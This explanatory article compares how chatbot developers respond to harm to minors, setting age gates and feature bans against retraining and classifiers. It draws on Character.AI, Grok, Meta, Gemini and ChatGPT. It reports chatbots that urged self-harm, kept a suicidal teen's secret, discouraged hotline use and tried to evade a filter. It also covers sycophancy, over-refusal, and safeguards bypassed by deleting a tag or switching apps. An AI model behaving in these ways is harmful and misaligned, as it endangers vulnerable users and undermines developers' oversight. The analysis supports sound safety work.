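# Removing access or fixing behavior: how AI developers respond when a product causes harm

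## What can a developer change when its AI product harms people?

When an AI product harms people, its developer can respond in two broad ways. An *access restriction* limits who can use a service, feature or model without changing the model. A *behavior fix* changes how the model is trained so that it responds differently to the same input. Chatbot developers have tried both since 2025, mostly because of harm to minors.

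Character.AI runs companion chatbots, which people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship. In October 2025, with several lawsuits pending against it, the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat with its characters by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Character.AI and OpenAI in the same inquiry, but OpenAI kept its teenage users and set out to change how ChatGPT answers them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18, automatically gets a version with stronger protections.

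Neither company relied solely on removing access or solely on fixing behavior. Character.AI had tried milder measures before the ban. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes some of them, including a link to a suicide helpline that pops up when a conversation touches on self-harm. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, has similarly called on AI companies to either address the limitations of their mental health support or disable it entirely for teenagers.

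Some of these harms are easier for a reviewer to identify than others. Sexual content includes romantic or sexual role-play with a child. In crisis conversations, a user brings up suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and the AI encourages it or fails to direct the user to help. Two Texas families allege in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot told a young user to harm himself. Abusive images are sexual pictures of children, or of real people who did not consent to them. In these cases, a reviewer can usually point to the offending reply or picture. Emotional dependence is harder to identify because it can build over months of messages that each look harmless.

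### From sign-up to reply

Suppose a 15-year-old joins a chatbot service and talks every night to a character she thinks of as her boyfriend. One night she writes that she wants to die and asks the character to keep it secret. It answers tenderly and promises not to tell anyone. The developer could have prevented that reply at several points.

The developer could have started by changing who could open an account. *Age gating* gives users different access according to their stated or estimated age, and its strictest form would have kept her from opening an account at all. It relies on *age assurance*, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from guessing based on a face or account activity to checking an identity document.

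Once a user has an account, the developer can still restrict her access to particular features. Character.AI's ban let teenagers keep making videos and stories with characters but stopped them from chatting freely. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also dates the change to November 25. In the weeks before, the company limited teenagers' chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit. A developer can also remove access to a feature for everyone or, more narrowly, to a single character. Character.AI took down a chatbot imitating the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which according to Nolan had kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

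If the girl can chat, her message passes through software that she never sees. A *system-level safeguard* is a layer around the model, such as a classifier, an instruction prompt or an alert, that alters or blocks what reaches the user. An instruction prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, such as a line stating that the user is a teenager and that romantic role-play is not allowed. A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories. It can score her message or the model's reply, and if the score crosses a threshold, the software replaces the reply with a refusal or a helpline number. An alert notifies someone else, usually a parent.

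Developers can use safety policies written by other developers. OpenAI offers a set of prompt-based policies for teen safety, which other companies can adopt without retraining anything. The policies cover subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and romantic role-play, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). OpenAI offers them as a starting point and doesn't guarantee teen safety.

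The changes described so far leave the model's *weights* alone. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how probable each possible reply is for a given input. A very long first round of training on a huge body of text sets the weights, and a shorter later round, called *fine-tuning*, adjusts them. To fix the girl's exchange, the developer would collect many conversations like hers and write or select replies in which the chatbot drops the role, asks whether she is safe, gives her a crisis line and urges her to tell an adult. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps until such replies become more probable and tender promises of secrecy become less so. In another version, people or a second model score the chatbot's own replies, and training reinforces the ones with high scores. With either method, the model tends to reply differently to the same message,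 without an extra layer between it and the user.

A written behavior specification records a developer's decisions about which replies count as better. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) defines it as the rules, values and expectations that guide how the company wants its models to behave, and adds Under-18 Principles, which cover, among other things, requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. Some entries in the Spec are hard rules that no user can override, while others are defaults, such as tone, that a user can change by asking. The Spec also includes short examples of how to apply these entries. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks the reply as a violation if it opens with ethical questions before getting to the plan. That reply would be a mild case of *over-refusal*, in which a model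 declines or deflects a request it could safely have answered.

A specification changes a model's behavior only after someone trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec an interface, not an implementation, and adds that it "describes the model, not the entire product". The company usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also gives several reasons why the models fall short. Training lags behind the text and sometimes accidentally teaches the opposite. No training process can cover every situation users will bring. And a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, which then cause it to behave incorrectly in an unfamiliar conversation.

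The last place a developer can intervene is the knowledge in the model's weights. *Capability removal* is an attempt to make the model itself unable to do something. The developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data or use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase an ability the model already has. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave the knowledge in place and only make the model unlikely to use it. Capability removal would do almost nothing for the girl in the example, because a promise to keep a secret takes only everyday English and some acquaintance with love stories, and a chatbot without those would be useless. The method makes more sense for a narrow skill, such as generating sexual images of children.

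### The lifted-restriction test

One question separates the two families: if the developer lifted the restriction tomorrow, would the model still produce the harm?

A model with weights *θ* gives each possible reply *y* to an input *x* a probability *p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)*. An age gate controls whether the model receives *x*. An instruction prompt *s* changes the input, so the reply comes from *p<sub>θ</sub>(y | s, x)*. An output classifier discards some replies after the model produces them. Only training changes *θ*. A developer can test the effect of training by removing the gate, prompt and classifier and measuring how much probability the model alone still gives to harmful replies.

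If an age gate were lifted, the harm would return. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs suing Character.AI, made roughly this objection to the company's ban. Jain called it a good first step but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that foster emotional dependence, in adults as well as children. The ban doesn't restrict adults, so they are already in the position children would be in if it were lifted.

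Withdrawing an image feature leaves the underlying model unchanged. If a company removes the button that let users alter photographs of strangers, people who can reach the model another way, such as through the developer API, can still use it to make fake nude images of those strangers.

An output classifier falls between removing access and fixing behavior because it changes the product's behavior but not the model's. The model still writes the harmful reply and the classifier intercepts it, which is almost literally removing access. But the user sees a different answer to the same message, just as they would if the developer had fixed the model's behavior.

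Retraining makes a harmful reply less probable in the model itself, so there is no separate restriction to lift. The reply rarely becomes impossible, so the result is best described by how often it still occurs. Filtering the training data should prevent the reply most reliably, provided that the filter caught enough and the model cannot piece the ability together from what remains.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes what happened when testers removed a safeguard, though one for homework rather than anything dangerous. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor their child instead of supplying answers. The feature adds the tag "@study" to the start of each message. When testers deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. The tutoring depended on the tag, and the underlying model would still do homework when asked.

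The test identifies where a change is made, not how many people it protects. A gate that keeps a 14-year-old out of a harmful conversation helps her, whatever the model would have written. The test also assumes that the harm lies in some output that a better model would not produce, which may be false for emotional dependence. When Character.AI announced its ban, it cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the harm comes from the hours spent with an artificial friend, a model could cause it even if every reply were faultless. OpenAI is betting that training can prevent at least part of this harm. Under its rules for users under 18, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The two companies' choices differ partly because they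 attribute the harm to different causes.

### Why a teen mode has to find the teenagers

Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, "not a separate app or model". OpenAI turns these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Much of the product is therefore a system-level safeguard, but OpenAI also speaks of "age-appropriate model protections". Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can fine-tune a model to answer differently when its instructions identify the user as a minor. The careful behavior is then in the weights, but the switch that turns it on is outside them, so turning it off restores the adult behavior without changing the weights.

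Outsiders can't easily tell how much each part contributes. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, which could explain any difference in the answers.

For the switch to work, the system also has to identify minors correctly. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident of someone's age, and let adults verify theirs. That policy accepts treating some adults as minors in order to treat fewer minors as adults. In Common Sense Media's tests, however, accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Improving the teen version does not help teenagers whose accounts never switch to it.

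A behavior fix aimed only at minors needs the same age checks as an age gate, so it is subject to the same errors. An age gate always lets some minors through, so protecting those minors still depends on the model and the safeguards around it.

A developer can avoid having to identify minors by applying a rule to everyone. When OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks in October 2026, it reserved some of the new limits for under-18s and applied others "regardless of a user's age", according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A universal rule needs no age check and covers every minor, but adults also lose whatever it forbids. That is easy to accept for sexual images of children and much harder for romantic fiction.

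### Speed, cost and side effects

The entries below are rough judgments based on how each intervention works, not measurements. *Displacement* means users move to another service because the original one restricted them.

| Intervention | Speed | Main cost | Reversibility | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Days to weeks | Lost users and revenue | Immediate | Displacement; flagged adults; loss of harmless uses |
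| System-level safeguard | Hours to weeks | Extra computing on each message; upkeep | Immediate | Blocked harmless messages; slower replies |
| Behavior fix | Weeks to months | Training examples, computing, testing | Possible by restoring older weights, at the loss of later improvements | Over-refusal; unplanned changes in other behavior |
| Capability removal | Weeks for unlearning; months for filtering, which means training anew | Highest for filtering | Slow, unless the developer kept an older model | Loss of related, useful knowledge |

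The two companies' timetables loosely fit this pattern. Character.AI set the deadline for enforcing its ban 27 days after announcing it, and according to SiliconANGLE, the ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users. OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles in December 2025 and launched ChatGPT for Teens eight months later, though that launch also included study tools and parental controls that had little to do with training.

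Whether teenagers' removal from open-ended chat can be reversed is now a practical question for Character.AI, which entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid. A buyer that wanted to let teenagers back into open-ended chat, and found a lawful way to do it, would only need to change a product setting.

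## What happens on the service when access is removed?

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers had been in place for more than ten months when the company filed for bankruptcy, long enough to ask what the ban changed on the service. After public outcries, xAI also limited image editing in its chatbot Grok, Meta suspended its AI characters for teenagers, and Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making pictures of people.

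None of the four cases is a full removal, which takes a feature away from everyone for good. Character.AI and xAI made partial removals, which leave a feature available to some users or for some uses. Meta and Google made temporary withdrawals, saying from the start that they meant to restore what they had withdrawn.

### Character.AI's ban

Reporters had documented a lot of harm on Character.AI before the ban. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism found many suicide-themed chatbots there in late 2024. Some advertised skill in "suicide prevention" in their profiles but drew users into role-play that romanticized suicide. When a tester told one character that they wanted help from other people, it acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline.

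Character.AI planned to end open-ended chat for teenagers by November 25, 2025, after four weeks of shrinking daily limits. Teenagers kept the creative features, and adults kept full access. The company also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age brackets. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than what its peers were doing. In 2026, the company added more safeguards for all users, including help for people who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations.

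The ban seems to have worked for teenagers whom Character.AI correctly identified. An identified 15-year-old could no longer spend the night talking to an artificial boyfriend on that account. Even the ban's critics mostly accept this. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the restriction reached only the minors whom the company accurately identified. Their complaint was about its coverage.

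### What teenagers could still reach

On January 8, 2026, six weeks after the deadline, Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the company had removed one feature and left other harmful ones in place. Its main example is Stories, a new feature in which the AI plays out a scenario with characters the user chooses. According to the complaint, minors could use Stories to produce violent stories and stories about explicit and romantic relationships. The complaint also alleges that children could still get into open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate.

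A Character.AI spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the company had been talking to the attorney general's office for months and was disappointed that the office had sued.

Stories probably reduces any harm that comes from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot. A teenager who sets up a scene between two characters is more like an author than a girlfriend, and the characters don't ask her to come back the next day. Stories does much less to reduce any harm from sexual or violent content, because the same sort of model can write the same sort of scene.

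Removing a feature for minors eliminates a share *m × f* of the harm to minors on that service, where *m* is the share of minors whom the company identifies as minors and *f* is the share of the harm that came through the removed feature. This assumes that the minors it misses carry on as before, that harm is spread evenly among minors, and that the minors it identifies don't encounter the same harm through another feature. Of Kentucky's two objections, false birthdates lower *m*, while a feature like Stories lowers *f* if it already caused some of the harm, or breaks the last assumption if minors turn to it after the removal.

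Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post on the states' October notice, cites company records in court papers that show more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is just under 10%, close to the share of users that the ban was expected to affect, so the company's estimate may have rested largely on declared ages. As a rough illustration, if 5% of the other 19.5 million accounts also belonged to minors, that would add about 975,000 accounts, and a gate relying on declared age alone would catch only 68% of all minors' accounts. If open-ended chat had caused 90% of the harm, the ban would then eliminate about 61% of the total.

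The 5% and 90% figures are invented, and accounts are not the same as active users. But the states argue that Character.AI lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. The new age-assurance system should have found some of those minors.

### Looking for tests made after the ban

An attorney general's allegation is weaker evidence than a test, and this ban would be easy to test. A tester could open one account with a 15-year-old's birthdate and another with a false adult birthdate, then try open-ended chat and Stories on both. The first account would show whether the ban works and what minors can still use. The second, if the tester wrote like a 15-year-old for a few weeks, would show whether the age-assurance system ever flagged the account as a minor's.

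Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that a public filing in a bankruptcy case contains a conversation between a Character.AI chatbot and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The character, supposedly a 21-year-old man called Kai, told the researcher that no one could see them. When the service filtered a message during a sexual exchange, the character tried to move to a private chat, although the conversation was already private.

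This conversation doesn't prove that the ban failed, because it's unclear when it took place, and the date of the court filing doesn't establish that. Chats from before November 25, 2025 would document the harm that the ban was supposed to stop, while later ones would show that someone presenting as a child could still be exposed to it. In either case, the software blocked one message and the model continued the same scene in the next, which shows a weakness in message filters.

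Even with a well-dated test, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the ban, because the company was also changing the model. Colin Adams, the chief executive, told the court that Character.AI had cut costs by further training *open-weight* models, whose weights other developers publish, instead of building its own from scratch. A character might have behaved better in 2026 than in 2024 because it was running on a different model.

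### Did the ban bankrupt the company?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. It publicly cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and *An Update on Character.ai* doesn't mention the ban. In a court application the next day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its failure to generate enough cash on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

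The costs were very high. Bot Mutiny repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration to the court:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total, about $7 million a month |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total, about $2.5 million a month |
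| Highest monthly revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Monthly loss as of August 2026 | about $8–9 million |

In 2025, computing alone cost Character.AI nearly twice as much as it earned in its best month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

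The ban could still have added to the company's losses. If the tenth of users it affected had brought in a tenth of revenue, losing all of them would have cost the company at most about $0.5 million a month, and the company would have saved the computing they used. Teenagers may have used the service more than adults did, which would raise both the lost revenue and the savings. Even so, it is hard to explain a monthly loss of $8 million or more this way. The "regulatory engagement" in the filing may include some of the cost of checking ages, but the company did not name the ban as a cause.

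### A restriction that a buyer can lift

The bankruptcy matters more for the ban's future. In their October notice, which Bot Mutiny summarized, the states objected that Character.AI had adopted the restriction by choice and that a buyer could drop it. They wanted any buyer to keep limits on minors' open-ended chat and to check ages by something better than a self-declared birthdate. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set.

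By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. Most of the dispute concerned users' private chats, which were included in the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the coalition also argued that nobody could lawfully transfer the platform without the safeguards required by state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws. If the court accepts that argument, at least part of the ban might become a legal requirement.

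The auction ended on December 2. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Adams said that the new owner was committed to upholding the company's safety standards, which is somewhat reassuring, but Smirks and Pangs had existed for less than three weeks and has no record of running a chatbot. A judge must still approve the sale, and the hearing is set for December 7 and 8, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

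### Grok: one entrance closed, another open

Character.AI's ban kept the likely victims away from the product. That approach can't work for fake nude pictures, whose victims may never have used the product. The developer has to stop every user who might make such a picture, because a single user can make and spread one.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers Grok through its own app and website and also as an account on the social network X, where people can tag it in public and get a picture in reply. People had been using that account to make sexually explicit fakes of real people since the summer of 2025, including illegal images of children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The practice became a worldwide scandal around the New Year.

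X restricted the feature in two steps. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that putting such a feature behind a paywall instead of removing it put profits ahead of children's safety. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make the images and links each of those people to a payment record, but it doesn't protect a woman whose photograph a subscriber uploads. On January 14, X announced that the account would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

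Reuters then tested whether the limits worked. In two rounds in January, nine of its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, but the Grok chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. With so few requests, that drop could easily be due to chance.

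X had removed access in public replies, where the pictures were most visible. That was worth doing, since an image posted there automatically can humiliate someone in front of thousands of people within minutes. But the model could still make the pictures, and someone who wanted one only had to open a different app.

Common Sense Media's testers covered all three entrances to Grok: the mobile app, the website and the account on X. They used accounts representing teenagers and found unacceptable risks in image and video generation, in the companion characters and even in "Kids Mode". Their results don't measure the effect of X's new limits, because they were assessing whether Grok was safe for teenagers in general. But they found that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers, so any rule that depended on a user's age would have had a very low *m*.

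### Meta: a suspension with a promised return

Meta had tried to fix its chatbots' behavior before it removed them. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed the company's AI to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Nolan that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Later that month it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to a smaller selection of AI characters. In October it announced that parents would be able to block some or all AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed with AI.

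Before those controls arrived, Meta announced on January 23, 2026 that teenagers would lose access to AI characters across its apps "in the coming weeks", until a new version was ready. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birthdate and accounts registered to adults that Meta's age-inference software judged to belong to teenagers. Including the second group should partly close the gap that Kentucky alleged at Character.AI, but only to the extent that the software is accurate.

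Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, stayed available to teenagers when the company suspended their access to character chatbots. These chatbots have names, personalities and backstories that encourage users to form a relationship with them, so removing them makes sense if the main worry is dependence. But a teenager in a crisis can send the same message to the assistant, and the reply depends on its training and filters. Meta therefore still relied on its behavior fix for crisis conversations.

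Meta planned to bring the characters back with parental controls but gave no date, and it is unclear whether it has since restored them anywhere. The controls would change who can supervise a conversation. Whether the characters would answer differently depends on what changes, if any, Meta makes to the model in the meantime.

### Gemini: a withdrawal that ended

Google's withdrawal of Gemini's pictures of people is the only case that went from start to finish, and the harm was different from that in the other cases. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google launched the feature, users found that Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian and made similarly false pictures of other historical groups. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people.

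Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22 but left other images available. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the causes on the company's blog. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a picture of someone walking a dog would not always return the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts (over-refusal). Both faults came from attempts to improve the model's behavior, and Google removed access because those attempts had gone wrong.

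The pause lasted about six months. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that Gemini would make pictures of people again with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

Google had the easiest version of this problem. Its pause applied to everyone, so nobody could evade it by lying about their age, and few people depend emotionally on generated images of historical figures. The failure was also easy to recognize, so Google could check whether it was fixed by looking at a batch of test images. Meta would find it much harder to establish that a new AI character no longer fosters dependence, since that might take months of conversations with real teenagers.

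### What removal can be relied on to do

Removing access works best when the company needs to know the least about the user. Google's pause required no information about users. X had to recognize a certain kind of picture to limit its public account, and the flood of those pictures on that account largely stopped. Character.AI and Meta had to identify teenagers, and their restrictions protect only the teenagers they identify.

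Removal takes effect quickly for the people and the feature it covers, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This is useful when a developer cannot yet explain why its model misbehaves, and it is the best argument for what Character.AI did. But the protection tends not to extend to close substitutes on the same service, such as Stories, a general assistant or a second app running the same model. A developer that removes a feature should test those substitutes on the same day, using the accounts of the people it is trying to protect.

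The protection also lasts only as long as the restriction. Google replaced its image model during its six-month pause, so lifting the pause did not simply bring back the old failure. If Smirks and Pangs reopened chat to teenagers next month, those teenagers would be talking to whatever model adults are using now.

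## How far does changing the model's behavior reduce harm?

Changing a model's behavior can protect people whom an access restriction misses, because the change affects what the model writes to anyone who reaches it. It is also harder to check. A tester can quickly see whether a company has removed a feature, but a model that answers a message well one day may answer it badly the next, or give bad answers later in a long conversation. Much of the public evidence on these fixes concerns ChatGPT and comes from OpenAI's own tests and those of Common Sense Media.

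### How a developer corrects a behavior

To correct the chatbot that promised to keep a suicidal 15-year-old's secret, a developer first has to write down what was wrong with that reply and what a good one would look like. OpenAI calls such guides taxonomies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company then estimates how often the problem occurs and asks outside clinicians to review its definitions. Next it trains the model, changes the product around it, and measures the problem again.

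Clinicians also write ideal replies to difficult messages and rate the replies of different models. Training on the ideal replies comes first, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's own replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the qualities that the company tries to reward, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward for a reply *y* to a message *x* is

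*R(x, y) = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>(x, y) + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>(x, y) + …*

where each *r* is a signal and each *w* is its weight. A developer that wants fewer promises of secrecy can add a signal that penalizes them, but every added signal dilutes the others.

Before release, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of test messages, and experienced staff chat with it to see how it feels to use. Some safety tests can block the launch. The company then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old model. After release, OpenAI watches live use for problems the tests missed.

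### The sycophantic update of April 2025

None of these checks stopped an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering users, the responses validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. The flattering reply scores higher overall if the weight on user ratings is more than 40% of the weight on the main signal.

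OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the launch had been a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Neither step involved new training.

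The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

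The same kind of reward could also encourage emotional dependence. A lonely teenager may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that always says it is glad to hear from her.

### Crisis conversations

OpenAI's largest published behavior fix changed how its chatbot responds to people in distress, covering signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The fix went live on October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to it.

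OpenAI measured the result in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT's replies in live use fell short of the taxonomies, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in substandard replies, live use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Replies meeting the standard, automated test |
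|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians found smaller gains than the other two methods showed. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two figures have different starting points, so they don't contradict each other. The clinicians' figures are probably the better guide, because the automated grader checks replies against the same taxonomies that guided the training, and a model can learn to satisfy a taxonomy faster than it learns to help people.

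Even clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. A developer that trains a model on their judgments will therefore sometimes train it toward a reply that another psychiatrist would have marked as wrong.

The live figures have a different weakness, because crisis messages are very rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In 100,000 messages, a detector that caught 99% of such messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about 50 real cases and 1,000 false ones. Small changes in the detector could therefore greatly change the measured rate of bad replies. Still, about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people a week at the billion users that OpenAI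 now claims for ChatGPT.

Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models, so training may not explain all of the improvement in live use. All three methods measured only replies, so they don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

### Why long conversations are harder

A model that rarely fails on a single message can still fail often over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation of 100 replies would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Real failures aren't independent, because the model's earlier replies become part of the input for its next one. A chatbot that has spent 200 messages playing a devoted boyfriend is therefore more likely to stay in character when the user mentions suicide.

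For the October 2025 update, OpenAI built a set of long conversations that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers requests that look harmless without the earlier conversation. The company trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of distress into account, and reported that safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

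Sometimes the warning signs are in a different conversation, so OpenAI has a separate model write short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time if a serious risk arises. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the update improved safe replies across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

A developer can lose some of these gains when it changes models. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on how it tested the model, includes a test in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out unsafe ones. The score is the share of the model's messages that break no safety rule. For self-harm, it rose from 0.816 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.967 for the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 0.901 for the GPT-5.6 Sol model released in August, which means the share of unsafe messages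 tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase in live trials and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Scores had also fallen the previous year with GPT-5.1, on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 then improved on all three.

A behavior fix has to carry over to each new model, whereas an age gate keeps working when the company replaces the model. OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model several times a year.

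### Rules and scores for under-18s

The Under-18 Principles in OpenAI's Model Spec apply to users known or predicted to be minors. They rest on four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from real people, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be open about how the system should behave. By the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI had added more specific rules. ChatGPT should not call itself a teenager's friend unprompted, suggest that it has feelings for them, imply that it has a body, or claim to be conscious. It should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the scene is not graphic. It also should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

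The rules on friendship go well beyond blocking sexual content. OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, said the company had tried to identify every cue "that might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

OpenAI published its first scores for these rules in August 2026. A higher score means the model followed the rules more often in difficult cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how often it breaks them in ordinary use.

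| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

The score for eating disorders rose the most, from 0.635 to 0.808, but was still the lowest. OpenAI says none of the differences was statistically significant. A rise that large would normally fall short of significance only if the test set had about 50 conversations or fewer, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

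OpenAI ran its general tests of forbidden content in August without system-level safeguards, so they roughly measure the effect of training alone. Adults' scores for sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.914 with the new model. OpenAI applied an extra safeguard outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users, compensating for the model's weaker behavior.

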